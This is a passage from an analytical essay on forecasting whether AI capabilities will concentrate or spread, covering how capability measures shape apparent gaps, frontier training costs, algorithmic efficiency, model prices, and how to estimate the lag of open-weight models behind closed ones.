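An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This is extraordinarily slow growth. Going from 10^10 calculations to 10^20 adds a certain amount to log log C, and to add the same amount again a developer has to reach 10^40. With the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use, the logarithm of the leader's compute settles at about 1.93 times the logarithm of the follower's. Taking logarithms once more turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, ln 1.93, or about 0.66. A measure that grows exactly like log log C therefore leaves a permanent gap of fixed size. (The proof also assumes that the measure's slope, plotted against log log C, eventually moves in only one direction, which rules out curves that keep speeding up and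 slowing down.)

| How the score grows with effective compute C | Long-run gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off at a ceiling | Shrinks to zero | Percentage of exam questions answered correctly |
| Without limit, but more slowly than log log C | Shrinks to zero | None in common use |
| Like log log C | Settles at a fixed size | None in common use |
| Like log C | Grows steadily | Playing strength in several board games, on the usual rating scale |
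| Like a power of C | Grows exponentially | Length of task completed |

The measured capability gap depends on how scores rise with computing power, as well as on the unit. A rating scale has no upper limit in principle, but in some board games ratings level off as a program gets more computing time per move. Beyond that point, extra computing time adds little to a program's lead over its rivals.

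The same capability can appear in more than one row. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who both use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. Her measure, the share of work that is right, can't go above 100 percent, so in time she will hardly notice whether she has the most expensive model or a cheap one. Her colleague wants to hand over the longest job the model can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. There is always a longer job, so he keeps gaining from the better model.

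If a job consists of many steps and the model fails at each with a small probability ε, it will complete half of all jobs that are about 0.69/ε steps long. Cutting the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent increases that length tenfold, from 69 steps to 693, even though the success rate per step rises by less than one percentage point. Halving the failure rate takes roughly ninety times as much training compute, but this kind of progress has no upper limit.

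To show both measures at work, the researchers used results from METR, an organisation that rates AI systems by the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In their illustration, both developers start level with GPT-4 in March 2023. The frontier developer's task length doubles every seven months, and the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at about 55 percent of the speed. Their published constants give these values:

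| March of | One-hour tasks completed (frontier, fixed budget) | Length of task completed half the time (frontier, fixed budget) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 51%, 29% | 64 minutes, 22 minutes |
| 2027 | 89%, 56% | 11 hours, 80 minutes |
| 2029 | 98%, 80% | 123 hours, 5 hours |
| 2031 | 99.8%, 92.4% | 1,325 hours, 18 hours |

On one-hour tasks, the gap widens to 33 points in 2027, then narrows to about 7 by 2031. Measured in task length, it grows from 42 minutes to more than 1,300 hours. The researchers describe the curves as stylised estimates and not forecasts, and the "fixed budget" is the cost of GPT-4, which is far more than most developers have. The table is useful because its middle and last columns describe the same two developers and come from the same underlying trend.

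In 1997, it took a specialised IBM computer to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A budget smartphone can now do the same. The phone has caught up with the supercomputer if the measure is the chance of beating a human, but the stronger engine still wins when programs play each other, so a measure based on those games would still show a gap.

The standard formula for such contests assigns each player a strength, and a player's chance of winning is their share of the two players' combined strength. In a game without draws, an engine of strength 1,000 beats a person of strength 1 in 99.9 percent of games, and an engine of strength 1,000,000 beats the same person in 99.9999 percent. When the two engines play each other, the stronger one wins 99.9 percent of games.

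### Percentages on a scale without a zero

Even an unbounded measure can appear to show convergence if someone reports the gap as a percentage. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong cites a figure from the investor Paul Kedrosky based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best model's lead over the model at the 90th percentile fell from 26 percent to 6 percent. Kedrosky interprets this as a sign of a maturing commodity market, and DeLong agrees, provided that the index is the right measure.

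The index has no natural zero, so a percentage of it has no fixed meaning. A ten-point lead is 10 percent when the follower scores 100 and less than 7 percent when the follower scores 150. Subtracting 100 from every score would change nothing about the models, but it would make the second lead 20 percent. Scores are rising across the field, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. As scores rise, a constant lead in points will shrink as a percentage.

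Economists who compare regions run into the same difficulty. *Developing a Subdistrict-Level Economic Progress Index Using Geospatial Data* (2026) tracks divisions of the Indian state of Maharashtra over about ten years. The ratio of the leading division's score to the lowest division's fell from 4.11 to 2.43, but the difference between the two scores rose from 0.198 to 0.261. The lowest-scoring subdistrict sets the index's zero. Moving that zero would change the ratio but not the difference, so the researchers put more weight on the widening difference.

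Kedrosky may still be right. He also says that early leaders could score almost fifty points above the average model, and a much smaller lead in points today would support him wherever the index sets its zero. But the model at the 90th percentile could easily belong to another rich developer, or to the leader itself, so its closeness to the top score shows how crowded the top of the index is rather than how well a developer with a modest budget is doing.

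### Limits of the long-run result

Fogelson and colleagues' results describe what eventually happens if each developer's score depends only on its own compute and both developers share the same improvements in hardware and methods. Either condition can fail.

Some rewards depend on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model performs best, a developer whose model scores 99.9 wins it and one whose model scores 99.8 gets nothing. The scores may converge, but at any given date the developer with more compute is still slightly ahead and wins the contract. Fogelson and colleagues leave such cases outside their theorem, because the outcome depends on several developers' models at once.

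Chance weakens the effect. If the contest is noisy enough that either model could win, a model with a tiny advantage can expect little more than half the prize, and convergence matters again. So a forecaster needs to know both how far apart the models are and how reliably the contest picks out the better one. In trading, where even a small lead can bring most of the reward, the contest may pick out the better model nearly every time.

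Equal performance doesn't guarantee equal reward either. Tucker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that raises users' engagement by 5 percent, which is worth much more to a company with a billion users than to one with a million. They also point out that some products, such as self-driving cars, have no value below a performance threshold. If an improvement shared by all developers lifts only two or three of them over that threshold, the market becomes more concentrated for a time.

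Private algorithmic progress would weaken the argument more. The derivation assumes that both developers get the 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms. If the leader instead keeps every new method secret, and the follower gets only the 1.4-fold gain from hardware, the gap in loss is larger and lasts longer. With the other values unchanged, it peaks at 0.55 after 5.8 years, instead of at 0.20 after 3.3 years. After twenty years it is still 0.30, which is above the peak in the original case.

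This is an extreme case, since some methods always leak or get reinvented, and Fogelson and colleagues are right that any shared progress preserves convergence in the long run. How long convergence takes depends on how much progress is shared. A study of 809 language models, described in MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), tries to measure this by separating the contributions of compute, progress shared across the field, and advantages specific to one company.

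Even with everything shared, convergence can come too late to be useful. The gap in loss takes about nine years from the start to fall to half its peak under the 0.155 exponent, and about twenty-five years under 0.057. A regulator writing rules for 2028, or an investor with a five-year horizon, would see the gap widen and might not be able to wait for it to narrow. In the METR illustration, someone who predicted in 2025 that the gap on one-hour tasks would be smaller by 2027 would have been wrong, even with the correct theory. A forecaster who uses a bounded measure should therefore work out where on the curve the prediction's date falls.

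### Choosing the measure from the use

A forecaster should first ask what further improvement in a capability would change for the people who use it or are harmed by it. If improvement stops making a difference to them beyond some point, a bounded measure is right, and its ceiling belongs at that point. If improvement always makes a difference, the measure needs to be unbounded. If what matters is beating someone else, the forecaster should measure the results of contests.

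| Use at stake | What further improvement brings | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Voice control with a fixed set of commands | Nothing, once it recognises them all | Whether the model reaches a set success rate |
| Code that an engineer checks every few hours | Fewer corrections, eventually none | Success rate on tasks of that length |
| Payment by face recognition | Fewer costly mistakes | Failures per million uses, compared as a ratio |
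| Long projects without supervision | Longer projects | Length of task completed at a high success rate |
| Litigation against a rival's AI | A better chance of winning | Win rate against the leader's model |

The success rate in the fourth row should be chosen carefully. METR's headline figure uses 50 percent, but few people would leave a model alone with a job it fails half the time. In the data that Fogelson and colleagues use, the tasks a model completes 80 percent of the time are only a fifth as long as those it completes 50 percent of the time.

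A ceiling on scores should also reflect a limit in the use itself rather than in the test. If exam scores bunch near the top, the forecaster should try harder questions before concluding anything about the developers.

The two forecasters can test a measure on invented developers before adopting it. If the leader's task length doubles every seven months and a follower always trails by seven months, the follower can always manage tasks half as long as the leader's. The gap is 1 hour when the leader reaches 2 hours and 100 hours when the leader reaches 200, so a prediction that the gap in hours will grow would come true even though the follower is no further behind in time. A prediction that the gap in exam scores will close is just as safe if both models are close to a perfect score. The concentration side would do better to predict that the follower's task length will fall below a quarter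 of the leader's by a given date, and the diffusion side that it will rise above three quarters.

Some capabilities, such as hacking, need more than one measure. Fogelson and colleagues note that much of the harm from AI in computer security may arrive once a model can reliably help someone reproduce a known software flaw. A fixed threshold is enough to measure that danger, and developers on fixed budgets will probably reach it in time. The number of targets an attacker can hit at once, however, has no obvious ceiling, and success against a defender who also uses AI depends on which side has the better system. A forecaster who predicts that "hacking ability will spread" could therefore be right about reproducing known flaws, wrong about the number of targets, and unable to say anything about attacks on defenders who use AI without measuring the defenders too.

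## Reading evidence on training costs

The case for concentration begins with the cost of training, so both sides often cite cost figures. Forecasters who agree on how to measure capability can still misread these figures, because "the cost of AI" can mean any of four quantities, which don't rise and fall together.

| Quantity | Recent direction | Would a fall count against concentration? |
|---|---|---|
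| Cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability | Falling | No, because both sides expect it |
| Cost of training a model at the frontier | Rising | Yes |
| A developer's whole research bill, including experiments and abandoned models | Rising at the leading developers | Yes, and more strongly |
| Price of using a model of a given capability | Falling | Hardly, because a model that is cheap to use may have been expensive to build |

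### Why a falling cost doesn't close the gap

In the formal model of *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, money turns into performance in two steps. A developer spends i dollars on chips, which provide fₕ(i) calculations, and its algorithms turn those calculations into performance:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Better chips lower the cost of each calculation (the inner step), and better algorithms reduce the number of calculations needed (the outer step). By the researchers' figures for image recognition, AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, so a dollar bought four times as many calculations in 2021 as in 2017. Over a similar period, better algorithms halved the calculations needed about every nine months, a fortyfold saving over four years. Multiplied together, these gains cut the cost by a factor of about 160, which would bring the $1,000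 photograph classifier down to about $6, close to its actual cost of $5.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this access effect with three imaginary developers: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none can build a model with some new ability, X. As efficiency improves, the large investor can build one first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the performance effect has enabled the investor to build models with abilities well beyond X.

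So far, we have assumed that everyone's budget stays the same, but AI companies' spending on compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. The company Mosaic later claimed that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. Then came GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million. People could cite Mosaic's claim as evidence of diffusion and GPT-4's cost as evidence of concentration. The two costs are compatible, because one is for matching an older model and the other is for training a newer one.

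### A worked example

To see how far the two costs can diverge, suppose the best model in the world costs $100 million to train today. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year efficiency improves by a factor of 3.92 and frontier spending grows by a factor of 3.57.

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's best model | Cost of the best model at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
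| 1 | $26 million | $357 million |
| 2 | $6.5 million | $1.3 billion |
| 3 | $1.7 million | $4.6 billion |

After three years, a newspaper could truthfully report that the cost of a $100 million model had fallen by 98 percent. Over the same period, the cost of training at the frontier would have risen about 46-fold, to $4.6 billion. How much better the more expensive model would be depends on the measure, as Fogelson and colleagues showed.

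The same rates give the delay before a developer that can never spend more than $100 million matches each frontier model. It has to wait until efficiency has brought the model's cost down to its budget, which takes this many years:

delay = ln(original cost ÷ $100 million) ÷ ln 3.92

The delay is 3.82 ÷ 1.37, or about 2.8 years, for the $4.6 billion model, 1.9 years for the $1.3 billion model, and 0.9 years for the $357 million model. Each year's frontier model therefore takes about eleven months longer to match than the previous year's, even though the cost of matching any particular model is falling fast. A follower can shorten the delay by increasing its budget, but the delay will still grow unless the follower's spending grows as fast as the leader's.

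### How the example compares with measured costs

The growth rate of frontier training costs is uncertain, and small differences in it compound into large differences in dollars. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives a rate of 3.5 times a year, at which the frontier run in the example would cost $4.3 billion after three years. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found a rate of 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the same run would cost about $1.4 billion, or between $0.8 billion and $2.4 billion across the interval.

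The cost of the most expensive known training runs has grown even more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost using Epoch AI's database and finds that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about a doubling each year. At 3.5 times a year, it would have risen about 65-fold.

Poleg's is a personal website, and the database can only include models whose costs outsiders know enough to estimate. The most expensive recent runs may be missing, so the chart can't show whether spending slowed or developers stopped disclosing it. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) expected the largest models to cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Someone relying on the database could score that forecast as wrong even if an undisclosed run had already cost that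 much.

The falling cost in the example is less sensitive to newer hardware figures. Epoch AI's dashboard shows chip performance per dollar growing by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, while *Meek Models* assumed 1.4. With the newer rate, matching today's best model would cost $1.4 million after three years instead of $1.7 million. Most of the fall comes from better algorithms, and progress in algorithms is harder to measure.

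### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The example's rate for algorithms, 2.8 times a year, is close to the figure of about 3 that Epoch AI gave for pre-training in an essay written soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model. According to the essay, the rate would be higher if it included improvements made after pre-training. Estimates for image recognition are lower. The compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet fell by 97.7 percent between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. The nine-month halving comes from a later study with data up to 2022, and is equivalent to a gain of about 2.5 times a year.

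The choice of models can change an estimate more than the choice of field. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured progress in running models, not training them. They used the prices of open-weight models, assuming that competition between hosts keeps markups low, and removed the part of the price fall that came from cheaper hardware. They found that efficiency improved about threefold a year. But this figure covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. When the researchers included every open-weight model, their estimate on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, dropped from a factor of 3.2 a year to 0.85, which would mean that efficiency had got slightly worse.

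The researchers suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed, and so didn't offer the cheapest way to get a good score. The higher figure is more relevant to how cheaply a determined follower could reach a given level, and the lower one to what a typical developer achieves.

Scale is another reason for the spread. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) rates individual methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute a developer would need to get the same result without the method. In the paper that introduced the transformer, the best earlier system for translating English into German took 7.7 × 10^19 calculations to train. A basic transformer did better with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of more than 20. Another comparison from the same paper gives a gain of about 50. On very small models, however, older designs can be more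 efficient than the transformer.

Sanderson and colleagues call such methods compute-dependent, and contrast them with methods that help at any size. In their experiments on scaled-down versions of GPT-2, three methods of the second kind produced a combined gain of about 3.5. Josephson, one of the researchers, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent methods supplied perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain.

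If this is right, small developers don't get the full benefit of algorithmic progress, and the access effect is weaker than the example assumes. If a follower gained a factor of 1.4 a year from algorithms instead of 2.8, matching today's best model after three years would cost it about $13 million, nearly eight times the figure in the table.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. In the experiments, the compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline in the larger ones. The very large gains come from other researchers' published results. The model Josephson describes had only about 165 million parameters, so the team never tested its main claim at the scale where it is supposed to hold.

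Josephson also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that developers can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though very few training runs take place at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than an independent researcher can afford. If so, the advantage belongs to anyone who can pay for mid-sized experiments, a larger group than the few who can pay for a frontier run.

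### Whether efficiency raises total spending

After DeepSeek's R1 appeared, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips, because they could now do the same work for less. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered with the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises when it becomes cheaper.

Epoch AI's essay agrees with Nadella's conclusion but not his reasoning, because the paradox isn't a general law. For example, more efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while more efficient cars have mostly saved drivers money. The outcome depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. If the price of AI halves and customers buy 50 percent more, total spending falls by a quarter. If they buy three times as much, it rises by half.

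Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly becoming more efficient. So efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, though this doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase. Investors might have spent more anyway because the products were improving. Dario Amodei, whom Josephson quotes, claims a direct link, saying that efficiency gains "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", limited only by what a company can afford.

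The history of computers is a reason to doubt that this will last. The real cost of a calculation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. American spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of the economy in 2000, then shrank relative to the economy after the dot-com crash, perhaps because most people had the machines they needed. Spending on AI could level off too once nearly everyone has a good enough assistant. The Epoch AI essay predicts that spending will keep growing, because AI might take over work that people now do, and wages make up about 60 percent of the American economy. Past costs can't confirm this prediction, because it depends on what AI will be able to do.

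Compute spending showed no sign of levelling off by late 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that usage was growing faster than the cost of computing was falling, and that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion during the year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

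### The final run and the research bill

These totals include the cost of serving customers, and even the research portion is much larger than the cost of training any one model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of that paid for training the models it released. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its compute more evenly in 2025, with about half going to research and half to serving users.

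Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending on compute in the prospectuses for their January 2026 share sales. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took these figures and estimated the cost of each company's final runs from what was known about its published models. They then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

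| Developer | Research spending on compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The rest of the companies' research spending went to experiments, artificial training data and models they never released. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research overall and 15 times as much on final training runs. People mistakenly compare a follower's reported training cost with a leader's annual budget. Here, that would mean dividing OpenAI's total research spending by the cost of MiniMax's final runs, which gives a ratio of more than 150.

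We might expect a follower to spend a larger share on final runs, because it can see which ideas worked for the leaders and skip the experiments that failed. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai hardly does, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its Hailuo models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that catching up is harder because leaders copy from followers too, especially when the followers publish their models.

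### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, is the most famous example of cheap training. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which would put the cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours, about 11 times as many, on more powerful chips and performed no better.

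If DeepSeek's figures are accurate, which some people doubt, a company outside the leading group could complete the last stage of training a near-frontier model for a few million dollars. That counts against the strongest version of the concentration view, which holds that only companies with billions to spend can get close to the frontier. It is weaker evidence against the claim that only a few companies can reach the frontier and stay there.

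The $5.6 million figure covers only DeepSeek's final training run and omits salaries. If that run made up the same share of research spending as final runs did at the three companies above, DeepSeek's research spending would be roughly $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because those shares cover about a year's work on several models.

The elevenfold saving in compute depends on the choice of Llama for comparison. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold each year, an elevenfold cut would take more than two years, yet DeepSeek released its model only five months after Meta released Llama 3.1. Either DeepSeek was far ahead of the trend or Meta's model used a lot of compute for its time, and two numbers aren't enough to tell which. The Epoch AI essay treats DeepSeek-V3 as one more step in a long trend.

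The essay also predicts that DeepSeek's main published methods will keep working in much larger training runs, so a leader can use them to get a better model from its existing budget, which is the performance effect again. Finally, money may not have been DeepSeek's main constraint, and a low training cost doesn't help a company that can't buy the chips for its next model. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the obstacle was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China.

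A forecaster who wanted to treat DeepSeek as a full test of the concentration view would need its total research spending, the gap between its model and the best one available on the day of release, and the same figures for its next two or three models. How much DeepSeek learned from other companies' models is a separate question.

### The price of using a model

Prices are easier to find than costs. For *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues recovered price lists for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive and combined them with records of how much text each model processed and produced on a test. Multiplying the two gives the price of the whole test. The total matters because a reasoning model can have a lower price per word than an older model but produce so many more words that the total price is higher.

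| Test | Yearly fall in price for a given score | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The last result is based on only 13 prices, so it is compatible with no fall. Earlier work found that prices fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, but it measured the price per word and did not allow for longer answers.

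Over the same period, the price of running whichever model had the best score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The researchers explain that if the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the best score costs ten times as much as before. On the science questions, models below a fixed price stopped improving much, while the best models continued to improve. In competition mathematics, by contrast, ten cents bought about the same score that a dollar had bought three months earlier.

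This is the access effect for customers instead of developers, and it concerns a different kind of concentration. If the best models become too expensive for most people, their benefits could go mainly to rich customers, however many companies build them. As of November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value on the science questions at low and medium prices, and closed models had most of the top scores.

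Price is also an unreliable guide to cost. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the fall in prices to shrinking profit margins, because prices fell faster when they included closed models than when they looked at open ones alone. Margins can also widen. According to figures Tom's Hardware took from the prospectus, Anthropic's revenue was 1.1 times what it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2025, and 6.8 times a year later. Using revenue to estimate those costs would have been nearly right in 2025 but almost seven times too high in 2026.

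### Cost results that would count against concentration

The strongest evidence against concentration would be a falling cost of entry at the frontier. To measure it, a forecaster could take every developer within 25 points of the top of Arena's text board each year and find the one that spent the least on research compute over the previous twelve months. If the concentration claim is right, that minimum should rise roughly in step with the leaders' budgets. If it fell for two years running while the leaders kept improving, companies would be reaching the frontier for less money, and the main argument for concentration would be much weaker. A single cheap entrant would be less convincing, because it might have been lucky or spent more than it reported.

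Few developers publish the accounts needed to work out training costs, so the forecasters should name in advance whose estimates they will accept. They should also use the same definition of cost for leaders and followers.

Evidence that frontier spending had stopped growing would also matter, but less. In the worked example, if the leader's budget stayed at $4.6 billion, the cost of matching its latest model would fall to about $76 million in another three years. The developer with $100 million to spend would still be 2.8 years behind each new model, because the leader would keep benefiting from efficiency gains too. This result would contradict a forecast that followers will fall ever further behind, but not a forecast that a few companies will stay ahead.

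The reason for a halt would matter too. If leaders stopped because extra spending no longer improved their models, followers would have a fixed level to reach. If investors had withdrawn from the whole industry, followers might run out of money before they caught up. Epoch AI found in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that leading developers were planning projects worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits, but judged a shortage of finance unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In a separate analysis from June 2026, it projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

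Rising frontier training costs support a forecast of concentration only if they rise faster than other companies' ability to pay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reported that Anthropic's share sale could raise as much as $100 billion, and that SpaceX had raised $86 billion in June 2026. A company with access to that much money could pay for a $4.6 billion training run many times over. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both how much the next frontier model will cost and how many companies could afford it.

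## Calculating how far open models trail

A company that can't afford a frontier training run can use an open-weight model instead, but it has to wait until a developer publishes one as good as the model it wants. The capability lag measures that wait as the time from when a closed model first reaches a given score to when an open-weight model first matches it.

Measuring the gap in time avoids some of the problems with measuring it in points. In the earlier example of a leader and a follower completing tasks, the gap shrank or grew depending on the measure. The lag is one year on all three measures, because the follower reached 99 percent a year after the leader, and changing the units doesn't change either date. But a lag doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. If the leaders start improving twice as fast, a follower that stays one year behind will trail by more in ability.

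### From scores to dates

The calculation needs a benchmark and a set of threshold scores. For each threshold, the forecaster records the dates when a closed model and an open-weight model first reached it, and takes the difference. Suppose that by 1 December the record looks like this:

| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 January | 1 May | 4 months |
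| 60% | 1 April | 1 September | 5 months |
| 70% | 1 July | None yet | 5 months so far |

An open-weight model should be dated from the day its developer publishes the weights. Developers often sell access to a model first, and the model is closed until the weights are out. Moonshot AI, for example, began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Willison (2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Counting from the launch of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the lag is 31 days to the start of sales and 43 days to the publication of the weights.

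Some promised weights may never appear. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November, it said it would publish the weights after finishing safety work. Until Z.ai publishes them, GLM-5.4 can't count as an open model reaching any threshold, however well it scores.

### The lag on release day, today and in the future

The question "How far behind are open models?" has at least three answers on 1 December, all from the same table.

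| Question | Period counted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind was the latest open model on its release day? | 1 April to 1 September | 5 months |
| How far behind are open models today? | 1 April to 1 December | 8 months |
| How long will open models take to match the best closed model? | 1 July to an unknown date | More than 5 months |

The release-day lag is the simplest to calculate. For an open model released on date D, it is D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (June 2026) calculated it for the 23 open models that had each beaten all earlier open models on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, scored 51. This matched GPT-5.4, released in March, so GLM-5.2's lag was 3.4 months. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60, and the lag does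 not estimate how long open models would take to reach that score.

Release day is also when an open model looks its best. In the worked example, the lag was four months on 1 May and then grew by a day every day, reaching eight months by the end of August. The September release cut it to five, and by December it was back to eight. A company that relied on open models from May to December would have been about six months behind on average, although neither release-day figure was above five. (The lag today also depends on where the clock starts. Epoch AI, which recalculates it for every day, counts from the last date on which the closed frontier was not clearly ahead of the open model, which would be 1 July here and give five months.)

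The forward-looking question matters most to someone planning around an ability that only closed models have, such as a regulator who wants to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model with that ability. The table gives only a minimum wait of five months, because nobody knows when the wait will end.

### Gaps that have not closed yet

It is December, and open models have not yet crossed the 70 percent threshold. The obvious forecast, the 4.5-month average of the completed gaps, would have put the crossing in mid-November.

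Averaging only the gaps that have closed tends to understate the lag, because short gaps close sooner. Suppose closed models cross a new threshold on the first day of every month for a year, and open models alternately take three and twelve months to match them. At the end of the year, five gaps have closed, each after three months, and seven are pending. A forecaster who ignored the pending gaps would report an average lag of three months, when the true average is 7.5.

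This can happen with real models too. WeirdML is a benchmark that asks models to write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of its results from the summer of 2025, found that open models had still not matched the advance made by OpenAI's o1 models eleven months after it began. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had released strong open models in the meantime. An average of completed gaps would have left this one out because it had not yet closed.

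Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They can't record how long these patients will survive, but leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis includes each of these patients as having lived at least as many months as the researchers observed. The calculation can include a pending gap in the same way, as a gap of at least five months.

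The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, works through the gaps in order of length. All three gaps in the table lasted at least four months, and one closed then, so an estimated 2/3 of gaps outlast four months. Two gaps reached five months, and one of them closed then, so the estimate for five months is half of 2/3, or 1/3. Leaving out the pending gap would change these estimates to 1/2 and zero, implying that open models always catch up within five months.

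The estimator can't be used to estimate anything beyond the longest gap in the data. Forecasting further ahead requires an assumption about the rate at which gaps close, and the simplest is that the rate is constant. Open models trailed for 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 months in total and caught up twice, so the estimated average gap is 14 / 2 = 7 months.

| | Pending gap ignored | Pending gap included |
|---|---|---|
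| Months of waiting | 9 | 14 |
| Gaps closed | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated average gap | 4.5 months | 7 months |
| Chance that an open model reaches 70% by 1 March | 49% | 35% |

The last row uses the formula 1 − e^(−3/m), where m is the average gap in months. If no crossing occurs by 1 March, there will have been two successes in 17 months, and the estimate of m will rise to 8.5.

Three gaps are far too few for a reliable forecast. A 90 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about two months to more than three years. A constant rate is also a crude assumption. Open developers usually make steady progress towards a score, so a gap that has lasted ten months probably has less time left than one that has lasted two. If gaps are getting longer, the older, completed ones will make the forecast too optimistic even after this correction.

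### The study of 17 benchmarks

In late May 2026, Ihle (2026) announced a much larger calculation, *How far behind are open models?*, which he and his co-authors published on the forum LessWrong. It uses 17 benchmarks and about 110 completed gaps, and most of the scores come from Epoch AI's collection. For most benchmarks, the researchers set a threshold at every five percentage points, starting from 5 percent. They set finer thresholds on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, because several models had similar scores.

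OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to pass several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1 became the first open model to pass some of them on 20 January 2025. On each of those thresholds, open models trailed by about 4.3 months.

The researchers dated every gap to the open model's release, so this one counts as a reading for January 2025, not September 2024. They did this because dating gaps to the closed model's release would bias the estimate. The only recent closed models in the data would be those that open models had matched quickly, so the lag would always seem to have just shortened. Dating by the open release avoids this bias but produces no readings between open releases. If open developers published nothing for two years, the last point on the chart would not change.

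The rule can also make a strong release look weak. A reader asked how Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could appear ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2 when closed models with better scores were newer than that. The researchers replied that the model was less than ten months behind, but it had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months. If no open model in the worked example had passed any threshold until one reached 70 percent on 1 December, that model would close gaps of eleven, eight and five months. The average would be eight months, although the new model was only five months behind the closed model it matched.

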